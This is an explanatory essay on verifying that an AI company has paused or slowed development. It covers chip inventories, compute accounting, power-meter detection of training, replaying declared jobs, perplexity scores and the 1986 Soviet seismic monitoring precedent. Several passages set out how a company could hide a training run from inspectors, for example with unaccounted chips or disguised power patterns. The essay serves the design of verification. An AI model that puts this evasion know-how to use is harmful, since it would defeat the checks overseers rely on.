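A withheld release is the easiest form of slowdown to check, because anyone can see what a company sells. Staff moves also leave records, but giving engineers new job titles may not mean their work has changed. An evaluator would need to compare what the same engineers worked on before and after the move, and how much computing power their projects used. Absolute amounts of computing power matter more than shares, because capability research can grow even as its share shrinks. If safety's share rose from 10% to 20% while the company's total doubled, and capability research used the rest, capability research would still have 78% more computing power than before.

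Anthropic's fourteen-day wait before using a new model in capability research is probably the hardest promise to check. A researcher could learn something useful from the model with a few questions, which would use far too little computing for a power meter to register. Complete access logs would reveal those questions, but the rule also depends on what counts as the end of training and what counts as capability research. The wait begins when training ends, so staff could use a nearly finished version a week earlier. And a tool that safety researchers build to find faults in training environments could also make those environments better at teaching a model to code. Requiring Anthropic to register exempt projects with an evaluator before the model is finished would reduce disputes.

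A large pretraining run is much harder to disguise from anyone who can examine the chips it uses. But outsiders have to show that no such run took place on any chips available to the company. Most technical research on verification addresses this problem.

### From chip inspections to compute accounting

The research largely goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who proposed a way for governments to check rules on large training runs without seeing a developer's secrets. The title refers to a language model. His system works as follows:

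1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It also records a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. It must match each fingerprint to a transcript that would have produced those weights.
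3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors physically examine a random sample to confirm who has them and whether anyone has tampered with the recording software.

Inspectors can sometimes catch a banned run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 10% of its known chips for such a run, and each chip saves a copy every ten days on average. After 30 days, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one copy, so a randomly chosen chip has a 9.5% chance of holding one. Inspecting 24 chips gives a 90% chance of finding evidence. If the run used only 1% of the chips, inspectors would need to examine 242 for the same chance. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, among ten million chips. For comparison, the International Atomic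 Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Those numbers depend on every chip being on the list and having recording software that nobody can disable. Shavit acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. His guarantee also covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, because weights copied early in a run could have come from a smaller, permitted run. The method is therefore better at detecting a finished run than one that has just begun.

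Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developed the idea into a broader scheme that includes compute accounting, in which inspectors check that declared work explains nearly everything the chips did. In simplified form, the steps are:

1. Inspectors establish which chips the company can use and where they are.
2. They measure how long the chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers.
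3. The company declares each job, using secure computers that keep its code and weights confidential.
4. Inspectors re-run random parts of the declared jobs to check that they are real.
5. They subtract the declared work from what the chips could have done. The remainder is the most that the company could have hidden on those chips.

The last step depends on a good estimate of the company's efficiency. If inspectors accept that serving customers takes 400,000 chips, but the company needs only 300,000, it has 100,000 chips free for secret work. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest assuming high efficiency, but an honest company that is less efficient than assumed could not then account for all its chips.

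### A hidden run in a million-chip fleet

Inspectors who account for 90% of a company's chips could still miss a large training run. Suppose the company has a million chips, each delivering 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The 100,000 chips that inspectors can't account for could finish it in 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. The inspectors can rule out a hidden run of this size that finished within a few weeks, but not one that took five months.

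| Time available for the hidden run | Chips needed | Share of the fleet inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 482,000 | 52% |
| Six weeks | 344,000 | 66% |
| 145 days | 100,000 | 90% |
| One year | 40,000 | 96% |

A slow secret run is less attractive to a company, since rivals may have overtaken the model by the time it is finished. But the company could still make a delay misleading by completing part of the run in secret and then continuing it openly. In six weeks, 100,000 hidden chips could complete 29% of this run. To rule out secret progress of even 1% in that time, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the fleet.

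The length of the hidden run also depends on the assumed speed, which is 40% of the peak Shavit gives for Nvidia's H100 chip. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach about 50% in training, and at that speed the run would take 116 days.

### Finding the chips

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips probably have many different owners, but a million chips at the speed in the example could finish the run in about two weeks.

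According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can resemble a hospital or supermarket from above, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected if their owners actively conceal them.

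Checking one company's pause is easier than checking a treaty. The company has accounts and suppliers, and if it rents chips, the cloud provider has its own record of how many it rented and for how long. An auditor could compare that record with the company's declarations. The comparison is weaker if the provider has a stake in the company, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. The auditor also couldn't tell from the rental record alone whether the company used the chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

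For longer-lasting agreements, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and requiring states to report where it is. Cameras and checks at data-centre entrances could then detect chips moving in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates these entrance checks as highly feasible within two years, because data centres already have fences and cameras that inspectors could share.

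### What a power meter can show

Total power use doesn't show whether a company is training models or serving customers, because both can keep the same chips busy. It is also a poor measure of how much computing took place, because the energy each operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the company controls. If a meter records 100 units of energy and a batch of work can use between one and two units, the company may have run anywhere from 50 to 100 batches, so it could run 100 and declare only 50.

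Measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips suggest that the uncertainty is about this large in practice. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated that, in the worst case, a power reading could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared type of work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. That limit combines worst cases that might not all occur together, but a schedule designed to cheat the meter could still hide at least 41%. With other restrictions in place and inspectors able to re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. In a million-chip fleet, that still equals 59,000 chips, enough to complete the example run in about eight months.

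The pattern of power use over time is more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so power rises and falls about once a second. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter at the entrance to a data centre and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute observations, with a 1% false-alarm rate. That would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, so inspectors would need to combine observations over longer periods.

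Of eight ways to disguise training, only large variations in the amount of work per step often hid it from the detector. The best version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. If the example run needed the same increase, it would take nine to eighteen months instead of five. However, the power data came from a simulation, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector.

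Tests on real chips have also succeeded, under easier conditions. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) distinguished training from serving and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy by measuring the power supplied to a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Inspectors would rarely get such close access to every chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses the chip's own activity readings, and its dataset includes 59 training jobs disguised as other work. Kimpson and colleagues report that this method was 98.2% accurate overall but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised jobs. Another weakness is that the company controls the chip that supplies the readings.

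Even a perfect training detector would not fully confirm a pretraining delay, because the company might still be running large RL jobs that it never promised to stop. Much of the computing in RL goes into generating attempts at tasks, which resembles serving customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and use may become unreliable as models do more of their reasoning while answering. An inspector would then need to know what each job produced, as well as what kind of job it was.

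### Checking the declared work

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so a verifier would repeat randomly chosen parts. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer saves the model at the start and end of many short segments and publishes a hash that commits it to those records. Only then does a random draw determine which segments the verifier will repeat. If the developer had faked 10% of the segments, checking 22 at random would give a 90% chance of including a fake one.

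This can show that declared work took place, but it cannot rule out other work. It is also difficult to apply to the largest runs. Chips working in parallel may add numbers in slightly different orders, so an honest re-run may not give exactly the same weights. *OVIG* (2026) says that exact replay is hard to deploy in optimised training, and that mathematical proofs of training take too much computation for routine use on large models.

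Chips could instead sign records of what they ran. Some already have relevant security features, but Baker and colleagues think current versions are probably hackable. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices that intercept data between chips could be added to some existing equipment, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in late 2026 |
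|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and bills | How many chips a company can use | Usable now, with gaps |
| Cameras and entrance checks | Whether chips enter or leave a site | Feasible with existing equipment |
| Total power use | A limit on total computing | Meters exist, but the limit is loose |
| Power patterns | Whether training is taking place | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Re-running parts of jobs | Whether declared training took place | Prototypes, difficult for the largest runs |
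| Signed chip records | What each chip ran | Partial features with doubtful security |
| Devices between chips | Which jobs a cluster ran | Early designs |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. It assumes that states will use AI for secret military work and will not let a rival see their models. A company that wants to convince an evaluator can disclose more than such states would. The full technical verification system matters most when the evidence has to convince someone who distrusts both the company and its government, as in a joint slowdown by the United States and China.

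Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less new technology. A large hidden run would involve engineers, data-centre staff and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues propose sending relevant employees on regular visits to an office secured by the verifier. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer cannot tell who reported something. But a small, loyal team might keep the secret, and employees who see only part of the work might not realise that a run breaks a promise.

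### Perplexity as a public record

Developers could also publish a measure of their models' capability, so that outsiders can see whether progress slows. For example, Jakub Pachocki published perplexity scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November. Perplexity reflects how much probability a model gives to each correct next token (a word or part of a word) in text kept out of its training. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities.

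A steady perplexity score doesn't prove that a company has slowed down. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes most of the company's progress in that period to training after pretraining and to models that reason at length before answering. Someone who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI had almost stopped, even though its products were improving rapidly.

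The score can also keep improving after new work slows. Pachocki attributes the sharp improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investments in computing. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. If it were 0.60, an improvement from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half the avoidable error, while one from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove only about an eighth. Smaller changes in the score could therefore accompany larger gains in capability.

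Comparisons between companies are even harder, because each company may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about a passage, with a total log-loss of 800. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes would remove this difference. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested such a measure, called bits per byte.

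Microsoft has published one comparable result. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation text, using the same tokens, and reported 0.819. But the text comes from OpenAI's internal code, which few rivals will get to use. A developer that had the text could also train on it and get a better score without building a more capable model. An independent evaluator could avoid both problems by keeping a test text secret and testing each company's models on it, including unreleased saved versions.

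Perplexity would be most useful for checking whether a company has kept a promise not to pass a stated score. Pachocki proposed such limits but did not specify the first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An evaluator would still have to find every model the company had trained, so the metric cannot replace an inventory of chips and the jobs run on them.

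### The Soviet nuclear test moratorium

During the nuclear arms race, the Soviet Union unilaterally paused its tests. Its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced in 1985 that the pause would begin on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the moratorium several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near both countries' main nuclear test sites. By July, American scientists were recording ground movements near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could already detect large explosions there. The new stations provided better data on how well nearby instruments could detect small ones, and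 showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners monitor a secret military area. But the stations started recording almost a year after the Soviet testing moratorium began, so they could not provide evidence about its first months.

The United States kept testing despite better evidence that the Soviet pause was real. The Reagan administration said it needed tests for as long as the country relied on nuclear weapons, and argued that the Soviet Union had completed an intensive series of tests just before pausing. Gorbachev's government eventually said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on February 3, and the Soviet Union followed on February 26. Verification can convince a rival that a pause is real, but the rival may have other reasons not to join.

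The comparison with AI is weakest on detection. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that scientists in other countries can record. A training run produces no comparable signal, and its electricity use and heat resemble those of a data centre serving customers. A developer can also spread a training run over five months, which a country cannot do with a nuclear explosion. And a developer that stops large runs can keep improving its models through RL or longer reasoning. But an AI company can give an evaluator access to its records and staff much more easily than a Soviet weapons laboratory could have.

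The seismic project is still a useful precedent because private scientists tried a verification method before the two governments had agreed to stop testing. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes for AI, including voluntary ones by companies. A developer could let outsiders install power meters at one data centre during its next pause and check the readings against its job records. This would provide the real power data that the simulations lack, but only for that site.
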